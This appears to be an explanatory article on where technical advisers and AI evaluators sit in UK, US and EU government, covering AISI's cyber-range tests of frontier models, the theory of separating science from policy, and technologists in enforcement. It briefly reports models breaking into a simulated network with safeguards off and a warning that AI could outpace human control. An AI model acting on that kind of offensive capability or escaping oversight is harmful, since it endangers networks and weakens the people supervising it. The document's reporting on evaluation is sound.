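# Technical advisers, AI evaluators and policy decisions inside government

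## Technical posts inside government and the decisions they feed

Technical advisers in government are scientists and engineers who give findings, estimates and explanations to decision-makers. Governments have long employed them in fields from drug safety to nuclear weapons, and since 2023 several have hired them to work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the new recruits are evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous capabilities or try to defeat the safeguards that companies build around the models. Someone with public authority makes a policy decision by choosing among courses of action, partly on the basis of values. A test can show whether a model can break into a company's network, but whether the developer should be free to sell that model also depends on how much risk the country will accept for what benefit. Governments differ on how much say the people who run the tests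 should have in such decisions.

### One cyber test in six steps

When a government wants to know whether a company's new model could carry out cyberattacks, someone has to measure what the model can do, interpret the results, set a threshold (the result or level of risk at which a rule or policy calls for action), recommend what to do, decide, and enforce the decision. The UK, the US and the EU assign these six steps to different people.

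In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside central government, tests AI models. At the start of December 2026 it published results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or programs practise attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as an imitation of a company network that had gone through a security review, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

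The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs similar tests. In July 2026 the two bodies worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which concerned a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But when the White House issued an executive order on AI security in mid-2026, it gave the job of building a classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CAISI's parent agency was only to be consulted, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical staff in federal offices. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run and document evaluations first, after which the European Commission's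 AI Office can run its own.

A hospital or a bank cannot tell from a solved range how exposed it is, so somebody has to interpret the result. In the Astra case, much of this work was done by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence and which AISI had consulted when it built its harder ranges. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tests did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may nonetheless be more secure than many real ones. In Washington, the NSA's director reads the benchmark results. In Brussels, the AI Office's staff interpret what companies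 send them, advised by a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026.

The three systems differ most in their thresholds. No British rule sets a cyber score at which a developer must act, and the threshold that mattered for Astra was OpenAI's own. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, the company reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The American benchmark is meant to show which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director makes the designation. European legislators wrote a number into the AI Act itself, but it is based on size rather than hacking ability. A model is presumed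 to carry "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice define their own levels of acceptable cyber risk.

Haigh urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor. Two days before the Astra results came out, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but were very uncertain about this. Burnham read passages aloud to a committee of MPs. In the same session, he announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's AI work and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes the G20 presidency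 in 2027 (Lynch and Corbett, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

An elected politician made those decisions. None of them determined whether OpenAI could release Astra, because current British arrangements leave that choice to OpenAI. In the US, the White House chose a voluntary framework under which developers can share models with the government before release. Horizon cites reporting that the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for that approach. In the EU, the Commission, the Union's executive, has the power to decide, and the AI Office does the preparatory work.

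Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bind the likely victims of an attack more than the makers of AI models. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it will tighten rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. In the United States, CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, and around mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. But President Trump has preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing" for domestic developers, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor that, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted in November 2026. Only the EU has an office that both evaluates models and enforces rules against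 the companies that make them.

### AISI, CAISI and the AI Office

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham, newly in office, broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce went into an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In December AISI's web pages still listed the old department as its parent. AISI says it had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and £66 million a year in funding. As a non-regulatory body, it can test, research and advise but cannot compel companies to do anything,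 and it sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them.

CAISI also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it inside NIST (NIST, 2025). It was to be industry's main contact in government for testing, and SSTI listed voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would check models for those who wanted to know whether they were safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By 12 October 2026 it had been renamed again, though CAISI remains the handier name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation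 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes its role almost word for word as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it has had no permanent director for much of 2026.

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law. The office is part of the Commission's directorate for digital policy and has no separate legal personality, so it uses the Commission's powers when it acts against a company. Since August 2026, those powers have included fining providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office therefore both employs evaluators and regulates companies, while AISI and CAISI evaluate models but have no regulatory powers.

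### Who holds the posts

People with similar training can hold very different positions around these bodies. The oldest is chief scientific adviser, a post Britain has had at the centre of government since 1964. The nearest American equivalent is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, currently Michael Kratsios, whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. Kratsios answers to the President in a formally advisory job. Under the mid-2026 order, Kratsios is mostly a consulted or reviewing party, including on the classified benchmark, but also co-leads the plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported that a senior Commerce official disclosed in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director to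 manage CAISI jointly with the department, which would give Kratsios a role in running a testing centre as well as advising.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the British Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Leung therefore helped to run the institute that tested AI models while advising the Prime Minister on what to do about them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung then moved to two lighter roles, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which also combine testing and policy.

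In-house technologists work further down, in agencies staffed mainly by lawyers, investigators or economists. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, set up an Office of Technology for them in 2023 under Stephanie Nguyen, then its chief technology officer. The agency pays them, and they report to its chair through the chief technology officer. They can tell a lawyer what a company's system does with customers' data and help write the technical parts of a legal order. The commissioners vote on whether to bring the case.

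Fellows and detailees do similar work on loan. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency and keep paying that person's salary. The Office of Personnel Management launched the Tech Force programme in 2025 to place technologists in agencies for limited terms, and it has been ordered to assemble a vetted reserve of outside AI experts. These people report to the host office day to day, and they usually draft and advise while a permanent or political official signs. Horizon, which recruits for such placements and so has an interest in the matter, calls the shortage of qualified staff urgent. There is some support for that view at CISA, which lost about a third of its workforce in a year and then received some of the heaviest tasks in the executive order.

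Staff of a testing institute have more say over their own work but less influence over what others do. Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI listed as its chief scientist in mid-2026, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's scientists answer to its directors, who answer to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. The scientists can choose what to test and how, and AISI distributes more than £15 million in research grants. They cannot order a company to delay or repair a model, although AISI says its staff support companies' own safety decisions.

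Members of an expert panel usually keep their outside jobs. The EU's Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office to a risk it has missed but cannot open a case. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI developers. American practice is looser. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology includes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The council answers to the President and has no power to make decisions, but its co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the executive order.

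A regulator's technical staff are the only group whose findings can lead directly to a legal consequence. The AI Office's evaluators are Commission employees who report through a line of managers to a commissioner. They can ask for documents, test a model and conclude that a company has not met its obligations, but only the Commission can impose a fine. An older example is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets national car safety standards and employs researchers who crash cars into walls with dummies inside and publish the data.

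### Roles that experts play

An expert's post determines who pays them and who signs the decisions, but it determines less about how they behave. The usual terms for that behaviour come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which the political scientist Roger Pielke set out four roles for scientists who work alongside policymakers. *Policy Experts and Policy Design in Regulatory Agencies* (Zarkin, 2024) summarises them. The pure scientist does basic research and has no direct contact with decision-makers. A university researcher who publishes on the inner workings of language models would be one. The science arbiter answers questions of fact and keeps quiet about policy. AISI's testers come close to this when they report that a model solved Zero Energy and offer no view on its release. The issue advocate tries to persuade others to adopt a particular policy, such as government licences for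 large models. The honest broker helps decision-makers weigh a range of options without favouring any of them. An adviser would fit this role by setting out for a minister what voluntary testing, compulsory testing and licensing would each cost and prevent, without recommending one.

Michael Zarkin, who studies regulatory agencies, wanted categories for a narrower group, people with advanced training whom government employs to analyse rather than to administer or decide. The "pure scientist" category does not apply to them, since policy advisers by definition deal with policymakers. Zarkin also found the "issue advocate" category too broad, because it includes both experts whom officials have asked for a policy and experts who promote one unasked. Zarkin therefore proposed four roles, ordered by increasing involvement in policy design, and tried them out on three decisions by the US telecommunications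 regulator in the 1980s.

The technician, at the bottom, works on a policy that officials have already chosen, by predicting its effects, justifying it or filling in technical detail. The engineers building the classified cyber benchmark look like technicians, because the White House had settled on a voluntary framework before they began. The honest broker, a category Zarkin borrows from Pielke, compares several designs at officials' request without developing any of them or showing a preference. Clear public examples of this role in AI are hard to find, perhaps because such comparisons tend to stay in confidential briefings.

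A formulator designs a policy on instruction and has a preferred solution. When the AI Office wanted a code of practice for general-purpose models, it asked independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has also sat on AISI's advisory board. They shaped the code's contents, but the decision to have one was not theirs. An initiator goes furthest, putting the issue on the agenda, persuading officials that it is serious, and arguing for a particular answer. The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell may be an example. It gave the Prime Minister a warning to read to Parliament, but the passages Burnham read out contain no remedy, so on that evidence the directors did only the agenda-setting part of an initiator's work. AISI's testers published the Astra results in the same week and acted only as arbiters, so one institute can evidently house both roles.

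Zarkin's scale measures how much an expert contributes to a policy that somebody else adopts, so it does not cover an evaluator with a regulatory duty, meaning a legal task of applying binding rules to companies. An AI Office evaluator who demands a company's test records or prepares a fine is helping to exercise public authority under an existing policy. There are three competing views on how much of that authority technical staff should have and how close they should be to those who hold the rest.

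Some argue that technical staff should measure and explain, and leave the choice to officials who answer to the public for it. Others hold that experts belong inside the teams that write policy and bring cases, because advice from a distance comes too late or goes unused. A third group would give evaluators regulatory duties, so that the people who find a danger can require a company to act on it.

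## The case for keeping technical advice separate from policy decisions

The first argument for separation is accountability. Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, or who bans something useful out of caution, but they cannot remove the scientist who measured the risk. Skill at measuring a danger also doesn't give anyone special insight into how much of it a country should accept. Harold Laski, a British political theorist, wrote in 1930 that experts fail to see that any judgement of theirs that goes beyond the facts carries "a scheme of values which has no special validity about it". On this view, an AISI tester should report a break-in and the conditions of the test, and leave the response to someone the public can remove.

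### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg quoted Laski's remark in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) to make a more specific point, that separating facts from values would be fairly easy if experts could answer every factual question officials asked, but often they cannot. He used "trans-scientific" to describe factual questions that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

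His main example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for some members of the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase directly with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60% confidence would take 195 million. The question has an answer, but the experiment needed to find it is too large to be practical.

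Weinberg had the same worry about reactor accidents. Engineers draw a tree of the ways components might fail, combine the known failure rates along each branch, and estimate, for example, one catastrophe per reactor in ten million years. He distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the tree included every way of failing. Checking that estimate by observation would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, during which one would expect about one accident. Science also cannot answer some questions about human behavior, because people vary too much. President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, because social science at best predicts how large groups behave on average. Weinberg also thought science could not settle choices about what is valuable, such as which field of research deserves money.

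A letter to *Minerva*, which had published Weinberg's essay *Science and Trans-Science*, appeared under the same title and complained that he had mixed together questions that scientific institutions can never answer and questions they cannot answer yet. The complaint is fair, and it matters for AI. Better tests may show how well a model copes with an alert security team, but no test will show how many break-ins a country should tolerate for the sake of a model that also writes good software.

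Some questions about AI closely resemble the reactor problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe. The usual engineering methods depend on being able to list the possible failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Nobody can check the estimates against experience either, because these catastrophes have not happened and the aim is to prevent them.

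Weinberg argued that scientists who face a trans-scientific question, one that science cannot resolve, have a duty to say where science ends. He did not expect them to do so readily, because it takes a kind of honesty that is hard for anyone with a position to defend. In the American dispute over low-level radiation, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin opposed most nuclear scientists, and neither side would quite admit that the question was unresolvable. An expert who confidently answers such a question has in effect made part of the policy decision, and the minister who relies on the answer may never notice.

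Weinberg wanted different procedures for different parts of a dispute, and illustrated them with the supersonic airliner that the United States had considered building. Scientists could use their usual methods to settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. Whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and for this question he favoured formal hearings in which opposing experts argue before a board, as they did in nuclear reactor licensing. He left the decision on whether to build the aircraft to politics.

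Weinberg supported separation more cautiously than his vocabulary suggests. He thought it oversimplified to say that scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends, and he called the border between science and trans-science "elusive". He also saw that the border could move. Once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, the dispute over a safe dose became much less important, because emissions were close to zero, the level at which all scientists could agree there was no danger. He asked experts to be candid about the limits of their knowledge, which they can do without a clear border between science and trans-science.

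### What the Red Book recommended

The document cited most often for separating science from policy is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other suspected hazards. The 14-member committee included people from universities, a chemical company, a car workers' union and the National Cancer Institute. The report distinguished risk assessment, which describes how exposure to a substance may affect people's health, from risk management, which weighs those effects against the other consequences of regulating and so involves value judgements.

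The committee's first recommendation is that regulatory agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between technical assessment and policy decisions. If an agency's scientists choose a gloomier reading of the evidence on a chemical because their superiors want to ban it, or a milder one because a ban would be expensive, people inside and outside the agency will stop believing the assessment, and the decision based on it may lose its legitimacy. The committee thought that mere suspicion of such influence could do the same damage. Defenders of separate AI testing institutes make essentially the same argument when they say that people trust an adviser who has no stake in the outcome.

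But the committee rejected proposals, one of them a bill in the House of Representatives, to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies and into a separate body. Its survey of agencies had found no clear evidence that policy influenced assessments less where assessors and policy staff were more separate. It also thought the two staffs needed to talk, because assessors have to know which options officials are considering before they can estimate how each would affect people's exposure, and the official who decides should hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is. Assessors in a distant body might also deliver their work too late or in an unusable form. Frank Press, the council's chairman, added in a covering letter that the basic problem was missing data, which no reorganisation would supply.

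The finding about influence should not carry too much weight. The committee compared how agencies were organised but did not measure bias, and its chairman, Reuel Stallones, called its judgements "necessarily subjective". The lack of clear evidence for a benefit also does not show that there is none.

The committee proposed new working practices instead of a new body. Before an agency decides whether to regulate a substance, its staff should write a detailed assessment that separates scientific conclusions from policy judgments and identifies gaps in the evidence. Independent scientists should review the assessment before the agency announces a course of action, because agencies listen less to criticism once they have committed themselves. The agency's own employees could not sit on the review panel, and no member could review a substance in which they or their employer had a substantial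 interest. The panel's criticism would not be binding, since the agency had to remain responsible for its decisions. Uniform guidelines would govern the assumptions that assessors use where evidence is lacking.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the distinction in 1984, and EPA guidance later used it to divide the people who work on a risk into two groups with different responsibilities, both inside the agency. By the Red Book's standard, the AI Office can house evaluators and enforcers together, so long as the evaluators write up their findings separately and outsiders can check them. That standard therefore doesn't support the case for an AI testing body with no regulatory duties.

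### A tester that cannot punish

One argument for separation is that a body without enforcement powers might learn more about an AI model than a regulator would, and learn it before release. An AI company knows things about its own model that outsiders cannot easily discover, such as which safeguards failed in internal tests. If it shows a weakness to an office that can fine it, it may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will probably advise it to disclose only what the law requires. Disclosure is much less risky when the tester can only advise, and it may bring the company some expert help.

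Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues described cited a partial precedent from aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs although it does not regulate airlines. They saw it as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. But they wanted the AI version to be independent of both government and industry, whereas AISI and CAISI are part of government. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk before a remedy exists, because fear of lawsuits would give people strong reasons to keep quiet even if the tester had no power to punish them.

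The main institutes describe themselves in terms that fit the case for separation. NIST, which houses CAISI, has long called itself a non-regulatory agency, and Lutnick likewise promised that the centre would not regulate AI. AISI calls itself a "research organisation" that builds an understanding of AI risks "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". It also says its close collaboration with AI companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches".

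AISI does not claim that companies grant this access because it lacks powers, and they may have other reasons to cooperate. They get skilled testers at no charge, and they may hope that goodwill will delay legislation. A company can also withdraw access it granted voluntarily. A body without powers can still face political pressure. The workshop's participants noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises research and has no regulatory powers.

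The accountability argument is also incomplete here, because it depends on an accountable person making the decision once the experts have stepped back. In Britain, OpenAI made the decision to release Astra, and voters cannot dismiss its board.

Workshop participants also wanted organisations that provide services to an AI developer not to audit that developer later. Engineers already have a version of this rule, called independent verification and validation, under which people who did not build a system check it. AISI tests companies' models and also works with the companies to improve their safety and security. It does not certify models, so it is not formally an auditor, but a team that has helped design a safeguard has some stake in whether a colleague can break it. This collaboration persuades companies to open up, but it also makes the institute less independent of them, even if it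 keeps its distance from regulators.

### Who draws the line

The main objection to this way of thinking comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments and courts use science. It draws on the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary-work", which describes how scientists pick out certain characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, to set it apart from activities they want to exclude. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked what scientists gain by drawing this distinction, whereas philosophers had long looked for the feature that makes science different from everything else. Boundary-work can bring scientists authority and funding, and it helps to protect research from political interference.

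One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured in Victorian London and competed with both the clergy and engineers. When the clergy called for national prayers during epidemics, Tyndall supported a trial in which the nation would pray for a chosen hospital and observers would compare its death rates before and after. Many people believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed nothing to scientific research, so an appeal to practical results would not have distinguished Tyndall from engineers. He stressed the theoretical side of science when competing with them. Gieryn concluded that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they are competing with, so its boundaries are "drawn and redrawn".

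In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff applied this idea to the scientists who advise American regulators. Her claim, as she later summarised it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that the boundary between science and policy "is not predetermined" and comes into being through the process of giving advice. If that is right, telling an adviser to keep to the science gives little guidance, because the parties are fighting partly over what counts as science. Jasanoff argues in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987) that all the parties use the language of science and policy to claim the right to interpret the evidence in ways that suit their interests.

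Jasanoff's best evidence comes from *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (1992), which traces the agency's attempts over two decades to decide which chemicals cause cancer. Proof in humans was rarely available, so the EPA reasoned from animal experiments, using written principles about what such experiments show. When Velsicol, a pesticide manufacturer, asked the EPA to submit the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. Yet when it moved to cancel the registrations of two Velsicol pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the same principles as facts.

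Other parties were no more consistent about where science ended and policy began. Under President Carter, a group of federal regulators presented its choice of tests and methods as technical, although some of those choices determined how cautious the government would be. In the Reagan and Bush years, the White House budget office thought the EPA too cautious and argued that some of the agency's most important assumptions had no scientific basis. Jasanoff found the same ambiguity even in the Red Book. In some passages the committee wants agencies to distinguish clearly between science and policy, and in others it concedes that policy inevitably affects how assessors choose among the possible inferences from incomplete data. AI testers face similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets or which safeguards to switch off.

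Jasanoff's history is also evidence against Weinberg's expectation that hearings would force scientists to be honest about the limits of their knowledge. In practice, hearings made the EPA take sides, so that its scientific judgement seemed to follow its policy, and each explanation gave opponents more to attack. The agency had seven cancer principles in 1972 and 17 by 1975, and a White House office listed 31 in 1985, but the argument was no closer to ending. Jasanoff (2005) argues in *Judgment under Siege* that such disagreement is normal in much policy-relevant science, because assessments of complex risks typically have no single correct outcome that everybody accepts.

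Experts can also use the separation between advice and policy to protect themselves. Brandmayr (2020), in *When boundary organisations fail*, studied the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, where scientists had advised the government beforehand. The scientists said they were not responsible because they had no part in policymaking, but victims rejected the distinction. An AI institute would probably face the same dispute if a disaster followed one of its reassuring test results.

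### What a negotiated line can do

Defenders of separation can accept most of this. National borders are also negotiated, and they still determine whose laws apply. The case for separation depends on whether an agreed line is useful, and some of the best evidence that it is comes from Jasanoff's own account of the EPA.

In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caused a furore by trying to justify a lenient policy on formaldehyde with the views of a panel composed mainly of industry experts and its own staff. Two years later a congressional inquiry revealed an alleged "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff considered too friendly to environmental causes to serve on its Science Advisory Board. Under new leadership the agency began to consult the board in earnest. When the White House budget office tried to rewrite four of the EPA's cancer guidelines in 1986, the board's approval,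 together with pressure from a powerful congressman, helped the agency to resist. The board's opinion was valuable because its members did not work for the agency, not because they had found where science stops.

The Health Effects Institute is an even clearer example of separation by agreement. The EPA and the car industry, persistent opponents over air pollution, set it up in 1980 to fund research on the health effects of exhaust fumes. Both sides paid, and advisory panels and reviews kept the research from becoming identified with either of them. *Keeping expertise in its place*, which examines two cases in British government, argues that such arrangements work in general because they let experts and officials work together while each side keeps its own sphere. This is how arm's-length bodies, which carry out public tasks at some distance from ministers, keep their authority. In *Boundary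 Organizations*, Lemos and Kirchhoff describe a similar shift among scholars, from total separation towards a blurred boundary that still guards against political meddling in science and scientists' domination of policy.

This reply answers the claim that a negotiated boundary must be a sham, but Jasanoff's last major example shows a remaining difficulty. In 1990 the Science Advisory Board produced *Reducing Risk*, a ranking of environmental problems meant to guide the EPA's priorities. The board's leaders admitted that the work was more policy-oriented than usual, and the committee wrote that subjective values always would, and should, influence such rankings. The public still treated it largely as science because independent scientists had produced it. The same reputation for independence that had protected the cancer guidelines from the budget office gave scientific authority to a set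 of value judgements.

The Red Book's written assessments are the best available remedy because experts must state their assumptions where outsiders can dispute them. AISI did a little of this when it disclosed that it had tested Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

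## The case for putting technical staff inside policy and enforcement teams

The Red Book committee wanted risk assessors to stay inside the regulatory agencies. Some people who have held technical jobs in American agencies go further and think experts are of little use unless they sit in the same meetings as the lawyers and policy staff, because an adviser who waits for questions will miss the problems that others don't know to ask about.

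Erie Meyer, who has been chief technologist at both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gave an example in *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (2025), a podcast by Sherman, Meyer and colleagues. Lawyers on a case wanted to base a fine on how many people had seen a web page, but were sure that even the company did not know. Meyer opened the developer tools in a web browser and showed them the code for an analytics service, which companies use to count their visitors. The lawyers would never have asked an outside expert whether the company had this information, because they were already sure it did not.

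Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who was chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in the same conversation that the answers to more and more regulatory questions lie inside technical systems. Anyone who knows the programming language can read some of them in the source code, but finding others requires testing a machine-learning model under a range of conditions. Edelson also noticed that lawyers, unlike engineers, tended not to interrupt when they stopped following, apparently because they thought the fault was theirs. Edelson began pausing to ask them what they had understood, which the author of a written report cannot do.

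Working inside the agency also let Edelson find problems unrelated to the original job. The Antitrust Division hired Edelson expecting to need some help with policy, but Edelson found that it lacked the systems to handle the volume of data in its cases, even in agriculture. According to Meyer, Edelson secured $44 million to modernise them. Edelson thinks every policy team should have at least a consulting technologist, because people who see a system as a black box with one possible outcome don't see what else they could require of it.

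### From suspicion to settlement

*Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of this kind of work. It divides a case into five phases and lists what a technologist can do in each. Georgetown Law published the list as a template for state attorneys general and regulators to adapt. All four authors were senior technologists in federal agencies, so they are recommending jobs like the ones they held.

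A small AI case from 2025 shows what the phases might involve. According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, a company called Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing put its accuracy at 53%. Suppose an agency with technologists on its staff suspected a similar product.

Before any formal investigation, a technologist would read the company's public documentation, try its demonstration version and judge whether the claimed 98% accuracy was technically plausible. They might also compare the claims made for rival detectors, to see whether such exaggeration was common in the industry. Technologists can also suggest cases. Meyer required the team to pitch them regularly, because otherwise an office tends to pursue problems that staff hear about through people they know. Lawyers decide whether a false accuracy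 claim would break a law that the agency enforces. The agency's leaders then decide whether to spend money and staff time on the case rather than on another one.

In discovery, the agency demands evidence from the company. Its lawyers have the legal power to do this, often through a civil investigative demand, which is an order to hand over information before there is a lawsuit. A technologist helps word the demand. The company could evade a request for "all information about accuracy" because it is vague, or call it unreasonable because it is broad. A better request would name the test results behind the 98% figure, the model version that produced them and the texts used in the test.

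Companies sometimes reply that the records do not exist. Meyer would then ask what they used for version control, the software that stores each change programmers make to their code. Edelson often had to explain to lawyers that a programmer may save a permanent copy several times a day, and that it would be absurd for a company to have no history of its code. Technologists can also help the agency reject a sample of data that the company has picked and ask for all of it. Lawyers still decide the scope of the demand and question witnesses under oath, though a technologist may help them prepare questions for the engineers.

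Better questions from the state can help companies too. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice told Bloomberg Government that technical staff can check whether a company can feasibly do what the state asks (*Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push*, 2025). Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at a firm that sells compliance software, expected companies to find specific requests easier to answer than vague ones.

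Once the evidence arrives, technologists interpret it and run their own tests. For the detector, they would collect texts whose authors they knew, run them through the tool, count the errors and compare the results with what the company had told the agency. Even if the detector scores poorly, lawyers still have to decide whether the advertising was legally deceptive, which may depend on what the company knew and how an ordinary customer would have understood the advertised number.

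If the commissioners vote to bring a complaint and the case goes to court, the lawyers choose the arguments, but a technologist can draft the technical passages of the filings, explain the other side's expert reports and look for contradictions to use in cross-examination. The sample job description in *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies*, a 2024 FTC staff report, also allows for technologists to appear as expert witnesses or help find outside ones.

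Technologists come closest to making policy during settlement. Nguyen and colleagues want them to propose remedies and to turn vague aims such as "improve transparency" into commitments that someone can check. For example, they can draft a customer notice that names the company that sold the data, the buyer and the date, instead of a warning that customers may have been affected by a breach. On Zarkin's scale, someone who acted as a technician when wording the demand for evidence acts as a formulator at this stage.

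Meyer also recalled that when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, was in the news, a lawyer suggested that Facebook could remedy the problem by no longer tracking people on its own site. Meyer opened the website of the lawyer's small-town newspaper and found a tracking pixel, a snippet of code that sends data about a page's visitors to another company. An order based on the lawyer's assumption would have left that tracking in place.

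*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak remedies are a general failing. The FTC's settlements typically require a company to set up a privacy or security programme, with staff and audits, and leave the product much as it was. The paper suggests that agencies may hesitate to order a redesign because officials doubt their own expertise, or fear that a court will reject the order or politicians will object. Technologists can help with the doubts about expertise but not with the fears about courts and politicians.

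Commissioners also vote on settlements, as Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026) explains, and can later undo them. In 2024, the FTC reached a settlement that barred Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that had allegedly helped users write false product reviews. In December 2025, the commission set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan among its reasons, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The commissioners had changed their view of how far the government should restrict AI products, a choice they would make under any of the arrangements described here.

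By mid-2025 at least six states were hiring technologists, and Oregon had modelled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB. There is some evidence that technologists change what agencies look for. Michael Macko, who helps run enforcement at California's privacy agency, credited teams of lawyers and technologists for its cases against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder. Investigators examined how the companies' systems handled customers' privacy requests, whereas earlier cases had relied on reading privacy policies. But Macko was describing his own agency's work, and neither he nor Meyer compared similar cases handled with and without technologists.

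The law also limits how much technical staff can help, because even when they know exactly which data to request, a company may be able to lawfully refuse. Edelson thinks the data needed to answer a factual question about a technical system almost certainly exists, and that the difficulty is getting it. Cohen and colleagues argue that federal agencies largely lack the authority to monitor how digital systems work, and that no law explicitly empowers them to compel disclosure of the technical data they need.

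### A central office and embedded staff

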